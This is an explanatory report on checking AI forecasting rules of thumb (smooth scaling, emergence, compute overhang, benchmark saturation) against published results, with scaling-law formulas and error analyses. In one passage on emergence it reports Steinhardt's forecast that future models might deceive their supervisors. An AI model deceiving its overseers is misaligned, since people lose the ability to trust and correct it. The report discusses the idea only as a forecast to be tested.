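# Rules of thumb in AI forecasting, tested against the historical record

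## What rules of thumb do AI forecasters use, and how can they be tested?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Governments, companies and research funders use these estimates to plan, for instance to decide how soon a safety rule or a power station must be ready. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, describes four main methods: surveys of experts, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and the extension of past trends.

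Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They point out that AGI is a one-time event that had not yet occurred, so no forecaster has a track record at predicting it. It is easier to check forecasters' rules of thumb, which are regularities they rely on without having formally tested them. Four recur: performance improves smoothly with scale, new abilities appear suddenly, spare computing power leads to jumps in performance, and the tests used to compare AI systems stop being useful on a predictable schedule.

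### Compute, loss, benchmarks and power laws

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Sarma and colleagues estimate that it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that, at existing growth rates, the largest training runs of 2030 would take about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

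Loss is a model's average prediction error on text outside its training data, so lower is better. It is sensitive to small improvements but hard to interpret. A 3% fall in loss does not show whether the model can now write a working program. To test abilities like that, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. When it came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the human experts' level of around 90%.

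In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by another fixed factor. If L is loss and C is training compute, the formula is L = a × C^(−b), where a and b are constants estimated from data. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts loss by about 11%, whether compute goes from 1 unit to 10 or from a million units to ten million.

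Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b × log C. Plotted with log C on the horizontal axis and log L on the vertical, this is a straight line with slope −b. On logarithmic axes, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Forecasters like such plots because they can predict the loss of a larger model by laying a ruler along the points and reading off the value. The straight line can be misleading, though, because each further step of that length requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

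A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that links loss to model size, data or training compute. Growth over time is often exponential instead, meaning that a quantity doubles at regular intervals. Exponential growth appears as a straight line when plotted against calendar dates with only the vertical axis logarithmic.

### The four rules in published forecasts

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, relies on the smooth-scaling rule. The group assumed that each further tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of computing hardware adds a year to the time needed to obtain the hardware. Compute correlates strongly with what models can do, so the group expected slower hardware growth to slow AI progress.

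Other forecasters extrapolate trends over time instead of scale. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extends a trend in time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

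The second rule concerns emergent abilities. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University policy centre, describes them as capabilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt based a forecast on this idea in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. He reasoned that a capability will probably emerge if it would help a model reach lower training loss, even if little of it is visible now. He combined this with a second principle, that larger models replace simple heuristics with more complex ones, and predicted that future models might deceive their supervisors and choose actions for their long-term consequences.

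Forecasters call spare computing power "hardware overhang". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software arrives. Steinhardt's 2023 forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, quantifies a version of this. An organisation that has trained a model still owns or rents the machines it trained on, and can use them to run copies. The compute used to train GPT-3 would be enough to predict about 9 × 10^11 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. At a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, that is about 3,400 years of work. Projecting the same ratio forward, Steinhardt expected the training compute of a 2030 model to be enough for 1.8 million years of work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million.

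That calculation implies a large workforce on the day training ends, but not a jump in skill. OpenAI came closer to the stronger claim in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that if AGI arrived soon, the progress after it would probably be slower "due to less of a compute overhang". The same reasoning appears in arguments against pausing AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, for example, warns that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase the overhang.

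Lifland and Jurkovic also provide a clear example of the last rule, predictable saturation. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems from one another. Their second method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks on which the best system then scored roughly 0.6. They set saturation at 1.5, about the level of the best human on each task, and fitted a logistic curve to the record scores. A logistic curve is S-shaped, rising slowly, then fast, then levelling off at a ceiling. Their fitted curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

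### The rules as predictions that could fail

Forecasters have moved between two rules of thumb, smooth scaling and sudden emergence. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes how OpenAI stopped expecting AGI to arrive in one dramatic moment and came to expect steady, incremental improvement. Both rules can be true if loss falls smoothly while some skills arrive abruptly. A test therefore has to name the quantity, the period and the size of error that would count against the rule.

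| Rule of thumb | Testable prediction | Failure condition |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth scaling | A curve fitted to data up to date T, or up to a given scale, predicts later results within a stated error. | Later results fall outside the error band more often than it allows, or drift steadily to one side of the curve. |
| Sudden emergence | On a named task, scores stay near chance across a wide range of scale, then climb well above it within a narrow range, with little warning in the smaller models' results. | The smaller models' results predict the climb, or it becomes gradual under another reasonable scoring of the same outputs. |
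| Overhang before jumps | Once a measured stock of spare computing power becomes usable, capability rises above its earlier trend by a stated margin. | Capability stays on its earlier trend, or jumps are just as common where there was no spare computing power. |
| Predictable saturation | A benchmark's early scores predict, within a stated window, when it will stop separating the best systems. | Saturation comes before or after the window. |

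The wording of a rule of thumb affects what counts as evidence for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-4.5's technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws, yet OpenAI discontinued the model. This supports smooth scaling if the rule predicts technical measures such as loss, but counts against it if the rule predicts commercial value.

Steinhardt's principle about emergence is hard to test for a different reason. It gives no date or scale, so if a capability fails to appear, a defender can always answer that it will appear in a larger model. Claims about a moratorium are also hard to test, since the obvious test would require a moratorium. Researchers have to look instead for other episodes in which hardware accumulated before anyone could use it for AI.

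### Why a good fit to past data is weak evidence

An analyst who already has the data can nearly always find a curve that fits it closely, but several curves will fit, and they diverge later. For example, in the time-horizon forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and Jurkovic's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about one and a half working months, which is ten doublings longer. Lifland and Jurkovic's median estimate of the current doubling time was 4.5 months.

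If that pace holds, ten doublings take 45 months. The forecasters also allowed for growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, for a total of 29 months, and growth in which each takes 10% more, for a total of 72. After two doublings, the three curves are less than a month apart, so forecasters could not distinguish them using noisy data from only that period, although the eventual dates differ by more than three years. METR's longer record did not settle the question either, because the doubling time since 2024 looked more like 3.5 months, though this was based on few data points. Lifland gave constant and accelerating growth a 45% chance each.

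The choice of model can move a forecast date as much as new evidence does. Lifland and Jurkovic made their forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*. The group behind that scenario reported in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that improvements to its model since April 2025 had shifted its forecast by roughly three to five years. The forecasters also had to assume a ceiling for RE-Bench scores because nobody knew the true one, and moving it by 0.25 points shifted the saturation date by around half a year.

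An out-of-sample test checks a fitted rule against data that were not used to fit it. The analyst fits a curve to results up to a cut-off date, then compares its predictions with later results. A curve that mostly fits noise in the old data will tend to miss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues ran this test on a method that combines many benchmarks into one capability score. They found that a forecast made with the method in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed.

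That is limited evidence for smooth progress, because the check was a backtest, a forecast reconstructed after the event, and its designers already knew roughly how the following year had gone. Such knowledge can influence which method even a well-meaning analyst keeps. A forecast published before the results came in is better evidence. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asks forecasters to fix their backtest procedure in advance and to score it, for example by interval coverage. If a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside them.

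Testing a rule of thumb also requires a baseline to compare it with. Steinhardt distinguishes "zeroth-order" forecasting, which takes the current state of the art and adds whatever improvement feels reasonable, from "first-order" forecasting, which measures the past rate of progress and extends it. A rule of thumb is worth using if it predicts new data better than the zeroth-order guess. Success over one year is only weak evidence that a rule will hold over the next five, during which training compute may grow a thousandfold or more.

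### How the choice of cases can mislead

Choosing cases after the fact is the easiest mistake to make, because somebody who has seen a jump can usually find unused resources that preceded it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the rapid progress since ChatGPT partly to an overhang of chip factories, digital text and office work already done on computers, and forecasts that the effect may fade over the next few years. The explanation is plausible, but as a test of the overhang rule it is a single case picked because progress was fast. A fair test would list every occasion on which spare resources built up and count how many led to a jump.

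Famous benchmarks create a similar bias. Histories of the field include MMLU partly because scores on it rose so far so quickly. Tests on which models barely improved, or which researchers abandoned, rarely appear in the charts, so an average over well-known benchmarks tends to overstate the usual speed of saturation. Much of the data also comes from few sources. In Costa's audit of the public record up to August 2026, METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements. These share tasks and methods, so they cannot count as 52 independent confirmations of a trend.

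Another habit is to plot only record-setting models. Ho and colleagues extrapolated from models that were the best available at release, and the RE-Bench curve ran through historical high scores. Records are the right thing to plot when estimating what the best system can do, but a record can never fall, and it rises with the number of attempts even when nothing else changes. If models' scores followed a bell curve around a fixed average, the best of ten models would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. An analyst who saw only the records would mistake the growing number of releases for progress.

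### Five possible verdicts

A simple pass or fail would hide too much, since a rule can have the right shape and the wrong numbers, or may never have faced a proper test. Five verdicts cover the possibilities:

- *Held.* The rule predicted data outside the fit, within the stated error, and the cases were not chosen for their outcome.
- *Held with changed parameters.* The general form survived but its constants did not, as when a time horizon keeps doubling but does so every four months instead of every seven. The new constants then have to predict further data in their turn. A rule that needs refitting after every result is of no use to a forecaster.
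- *Failed.* The stated failure condition occurred.
- *Measurement artefact.* The pattern disappears when researchers score or scale the same outputs in another reasonable way.
- *Not fairly tested.* The data are missing, too few or too selective to decide. The idea that time horizons rise smoothly with training compute comes close to this. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR 50% time horizon. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a METR time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems lacked a compute estimate.

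## Has training loss fallen as scaling laws predicted?

Smooth scaling has had its fairest tests on loss, because loss reflects even small improvements. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the others were not holding the model back:

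- L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary
- L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training data
- L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050, where C is training compute, divided as well as possible between model size and data

N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants that depend on how the researchers split text into tokens. L is the loss in nats per token. A loss of L nats corresponds to a choice among e^L equally likely tokens.

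Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations, and estimated C_c at 3.1 × 10^8. With that value, their formula predicts a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day, equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens. Ten petaflop/s-days reduce the predicted loss by 11%, to 2.37, equivalent to about 11 tokens.

### A formula with a floor

A pure power law heads towards zero, which real text does not allow, since even a perfect predictor could not guess every next word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 models:

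L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens, D. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their ideas, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For that model, the corrected constants give a predicted loss of 1.974, which is the sum of E, a size penalty of 0.0815 and a data penalty of 0.0752.

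With ten times more compute, N and D can each grow by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties shrink to 0.0546 and 0.0493, and the loss falls by only 2.7%, to 1.921, although the part above the floor falls by 34%. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 1.8%.

The gap between 2.7% and Kaplan's 11% is mostly due to scale. At 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, within the range of compute that Kaplan and colleagues studied, the formula with a floor has a local slope of 0.050, the same as theirs. At Chinchilla's size, the slope is 0.014. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found exponents near 0.05 in nearly all studies that left out the floor. An analyst who had data only from small models could easily mistake the curve for a straight line.

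### Forecasts made before the result

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, extended the 2020 scaling trend by two orders of magnitude in compute and found at most a slight departure from the power law.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a harder test. The company fitted a power law with a floor to models trained by the same methods as GPT-4, with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, and without looking at partial results, OpenAI predicted the final loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It reports that the prediction was highly accurate, but it published the forecast together with the result, gave no numerical error and withheld the amount of compute, so outsiders have to take most of this on trust.

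Marin, an open project, pre-registered its forecast, recording it before the result was known. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* documents one model in the project's Delphi suite. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and used it to predict the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 operations to train. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, although the largest model used more than 300 times the compute of any run in the fit.

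The team then tried a different architecture, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team pre-registered a loss of 2.252 and that the finished model achieved a lower loss. The difference is still a forecasting error, even though lower loss is better, and one such run cannot show whether the method tends to predict losses that are too high.

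### The 2020 recipe for spending compute

Kaplan and colleagues also found that as training compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. They therefore recommended using ten times more compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on about 1.8 times more tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

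Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, more than four times its data and the same amount of compute. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. But it also used a better optimiser, and its larger dataset may have contained more of the test material, so model size and data quantity may not explain the whole difference. A smaller experiment at 10^21 operations avoided some of these problems. In it, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the size recommended in the new analysis, beat a 4.74-billion-parameter model sized using the 2020 recipe.

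The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of only 1.3%. But a well-proportioned model could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about 43% of the compute.

The error came from experimental details. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the parameters change during training, because Kaplan's team had not adjusted it to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) first reproduced an exponent close to 0.88, Kaplan's figure for model size before a correction for batch size. Counting the compute in the model's last layer then lowered the exponent to 0.699, fixing the warm-up phase lowered it to 0.603, and tuning the optimiser lowered it to 0.518. The last step used no learning-rate decay, so the schedule was probably not the main cause.

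Other work supports a roughly equal split. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek obtained exponents of 0.524 for model size and 0.476 for data.

None of this showed up as a kink in the loss curve. GPT-3's loss was close to the 2020 trend partly because OpenAI trained it the way the trend assumed. A scaling law describes the results of one training recipe, and a smooth curve is not evidence that the recipe is the best available.

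### A smooth curve with the wrong constants

The 2022 work also contained an error. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and the third, which fitted the formula for L(N, D), disagreed with the others. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading each point's position and colour, then refitted the formula and got substantially different constants.

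They identified two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. More seriously, the fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early, as one of the original authors confirmed. The early stop also explained an implausibly narrow confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

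*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check, reading the chart more precisely, and found an interval more than forty times wider. Its central estimate of about 0.50 agreed with the main finding of equal scaling. The original constants implied around 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones gave about 20, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla.

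The table compares the losses that the two sets of constants predict, using the unrounded version of the original fit.

| Parameters and training tokens | Original 2022 fit | Corrected 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion and 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original and corrected fits both give smooth curves, and for the small model they agree to two decimal places. With a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.81, but under the corrected fit, loss never falls that low at any scale.

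Careful fitting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard procedure to four published sets of training runs. They then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well, and extrapolated the curves to 300 times the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Poor optimisation caused part of the spread, but on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend that forecasters report the whole range of near-optimal fits.

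Differences in method seem to explain much of the contrast with Marin's accurate forecast. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on seven Delphi runs that were larger than any used for fitting. Marin's own forecast missed by 0.0182 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the formula predicted large runs poorly, and that its errors grew with the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs.

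Even with Delphi's consistent recipe, accurate prediction depends on the number of runs. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used the Delphi suite to predict loss on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The fit became inaccurate when it excluded enough of the larger models.

### Where the line might bend

Kaplan and colleagues calculated the point at which their own scaling laws would have to break down. Their recipe increased training data so slowly that the lowest loss the data allowed would fall only as C^(−0.03), where C is training compute, while their compute law predicted that loss would fall as C^(−0.05). Beyond around 10^4 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10^23 operations), give or take a factor of ten, the compute law therefore predicted a lower loss than the data allowed. Chinchilla's training used about two thirds of that amount of compute.

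The contradiction came largely from the recipe for how fast to increase training data with compute. If data grow as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, the data-limited loss falls as C^(−0.048), almost as fast as the compute law requires. A forecaster would therefore have been wrong to read the crossing point as a limit on language models.

Real bends are still possible. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their data, so fits to the smallest and largest models gave different optimal model sizes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula that smoothly joins several power-law segments. It reports that a few segments are usually enough and that the formula extrapolates accurately. However, with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is only weak evidence for it. An analyst also cannot fit a bend that lies entirely beyond the data.

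A shortage of text is a more concrete threat, since compute is growing much faster than the supply of web pages. The formula for L(N, D) assumes fresh data and implies that a larger model always has a lower loss. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* that this fails when developers hold the data fixed and keep adding parameters or passes through the same text. The models overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that do not carry over to new text. Penalising large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than is standard restored a steady power law in model size, although the loss still levelled off towards a floor.

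Changes to architecture and training method tend to shift the whole curve, and scaling laws don't predict when these shifts will happen. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the company's new recipe needs 58 times less compute than the open-weight model Kimi K2 to reach the same loss on a set of mathematics problems. This is a developer's estimate on one kind of text. But if gains even a fraction of that size are common, forecasts from an old curve will be too pessimistic.

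Average loss can also hide uneven progress. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual test sets mix very different kinds of text, which makes the overall trend look cleaner than the trends for each kind. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that there is still no accepted explanation of why loss follows a power law. Without one, it is hard to predict where the law will stop working.

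### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

Much recent progress has come from further training after a model has learned to predict the next word. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Researchers usually track the share of problems solved, called the pass rate, which cannot follow a rising power law for long because it cannot exceed 100%.

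*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve instead:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B sets the steepness. The fits were more stable than power-law fits, though most exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a simpler rule under which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both matched the data they were fitted to almost perfectly. Extrapolation was reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics and more erratic in coding and planning. This twofold range is much smaller than the 300-fold range in the test of loss.

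The choice between the two rules matters more for longer extrapolations. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80% and follows the S-curve with B = 1. It reaches 50% at C_mid, 75% with ten times that compute and 79% with a hundred times. A straight line with the same slope at C_mid would give 85% with ten times the compute and an impossible 119% with a hundred times.

Models can also use more computation at answer time, by spending longer on a question or trying it repeatedly. The benefit of repeated tries is easy to calculate when they are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. The average failure rate over many problems falls more slowly, because the hard problems remain unsolved. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law.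 The exact shape depends on the mix of problems, and extra attempts help only if somebody can recognise the correct answer. Advance forecasts like Marin's are hard to find for this kind of scaling.

### The verdict on loss

For loss alone, the smooth-scaling rule *held with changed parameters*. The curve kept its general shape when researchers added a floor below which loss cannot fall, but its constants changed with each correction and each new training recipe. Within a single recipe, the verdict can be *held*, at least up to 10^23 operations, where Marin's pre-registered forecast succeeded. That is only about a sixth of the compute DeepMind had already used for Gopher. For much larger runs, the evidence comes mainly from developers' own accounts, such as OpenAI's account of GPT-4. The 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data *failed*. Scaling of reinforcement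 learning and answer-time computation is *not fairly tested* over the ranges of compute that a forecast of several years would need.

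## Can benchmark scores be predicted from scale?

Researchers usually predict a benchmark score in two steps. They predict loss from scale with a scaling law, then convert the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this as the traditional approach and notes that the fitted constants do not carry over from one pairing of model and benchmark to another.

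### From scale to loss to score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, published a version with all its constants. They trained 16 small "ladder" models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of two much larger models of the same family. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

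All the benchmarks were multiple-choice. A model's answer was the option whose text it rated most probable, adjusted for length. The loss in this method is a task loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer. For MMLU, the first step gave

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second step turned L into a score:

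Score = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

When L is very high, the score is 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. As L falls, the score rises, fastest around L = 0.62, and then levels off towards 100%.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first formula gives 0.45 + 0.208 + 0.095 = 0.753, and the second converts this to 52%. The model actually scored about 49%. Most of that gap comes from rounding the constants to two decimal places, since the prediction with unrounded constants missed by only 0.6 points.

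When Bhagia and colleagues skipped the middle step and predicted scores directly from N and D, the average error was over 30 points, compared with about 4 points for the two-step method.

### Where the errors enter

The table shows errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as percentages of the true value. The middle column tests the second step alone, using the model's actual loss.

| Benchmark | Questions | Loss predicted from scale | Score predicted from actual loss | Both steps together |
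|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 10,042 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The two errors partly cancelled on Social IQa and added up on ARC-Challenge, where the final forecast was 10 points too low. A forecaster cannot tell beforehand whether the errors will cancel or add up.

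The steeper the S-curve, the more an error in predicted loss changes the forecast score. An error of 0.01 moves the MMLU forecast by at most 0.9 points but can move the HellaSwag forecast by 2.3. The top of the curve is also partly assumed. Small models rarely score well enough to show its shape there, so Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and a perfect score.

Short benchmarks add sampling noise. At a true score of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points on a test of 500 questions but 0.4 points on one the size of MMLU. Bhagia and colleagues found that benchmarks on which a small model's loss fluctuated late in training tended to have larger errors in the second step, which makes this fluctuation a useful warning sign. They left two especially noisy benchmarks out of their main results, so their average error is somewhat lower than a forecaster should expect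 on an arbitrary test.

A deeper problem is that the loss on the correct answer doesn't depend on how probable the model finds each wrong answer. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on individual questions followed training compute, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When the score also compared the correct answer with the other options, that share fell to about 40%, and marking each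 answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

As a remedy, Bhagia and colleagues included the wrong answers in the loss. This made the second step more accurate, but the average error of the full forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 5.2% to 8.4%. The new quantity varied so little between models that a small error in predicting it became a large error in the predicted score.

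The method also depends on how the test presents its questions. If a model must answer with the letter A, B, C or D, small models score no better than chance, so their scores show no trend to fit. For that format, Bhagia and colleagues needed results from the large models' own training, up to about halfway through the 7-billion-parameter run.

### Early forecasts from GPT-3 and GPT-4

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) made one of the first public forecasts of benchmark scores from scale. The GPT-3 paper had reported results for eight model sizes on 11 categories of benchmark. Finnveden rescaled these scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable score, plotted them against each model's loss, and extended the trends with both straight lines and S-curves. Finnveden thought that the straight lines would probably be too optimistic above 90%, and that the S-curves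 were more likely to be too low than too high.

Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times GPT-3's training compute, provided a test in 2022. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden reported that PaLM's average score was right on the S-curve fitted to GPT-3's results. But PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and below it on question answering, sentence completion and pronoun puzzles.

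Finnveden gave little importance to the predictions being accurate on average, because the category weights were arbitrary and PaLM's loss, which Google had not published, had to be inferred from its size and data. Two years of better training methods should also have lifted PaLM above a trend based on scale alone, so its on-trend average may have been slightly worse than expected. GPT-4's results were similarly mixed on the four benchmarks with available scores. Its average was on trend, but it scored above trend on school science and below trend on two others.

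OpenAI made a stricter test with HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company registered predictions based on models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It used a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models almost never solve them and nobody can estimate such low pass rates well. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI says its prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI did not report the size of the prediction errors.

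People also usually quote the ordinary average of a model's success rates, not the average of their logarithms. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a percentage gives 30%. A good forecast of the average logarithm may therefore not give a good forecast of the ordinary average.

### Why averages are easier to predict than single tasks

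*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) measured the contrast that Finnveden had noticed. Owen fitted curves relating compute to scores for eleven model architectures, then extrapolated them to ten times more compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

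Averaging explains some of the difference. If forecasts for 25 tasks each miss by about 10 points and the errors are independent, the high and low misses largely cancel, and the forecast for the average misses by about 10/√25 = 2 points.

Real errors are partly shared, for example when the loss forecast is too optimistic for every task. If each 10-point error combines a shared part of 6 points with an independent part of 8 (since 6² + 8² = 10²), the average over 25 tasks misses by √(6² + 8²/25), or 6.2 points, and adding more tasks cannot bring it below 6.

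Averaging scores across tasks hides jumps on individual tasks. If ten tasks each go from 0% to 100% at a different scale, their average climbs in ten steps of 10 points and looks fairly smooth. A forecaster can use the average to predict general ability, but not to predict which skills models will gain next.

Later work has tried to improve single-task forecasts. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used an early part of one model's training run to predict its scores on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. Owen's method, an S-curve based on compute, missed by 5.5 points on average, and a curve based on loss missed by 5.9. The compute curve was almost exact on OpenBookQA but missed by 13 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

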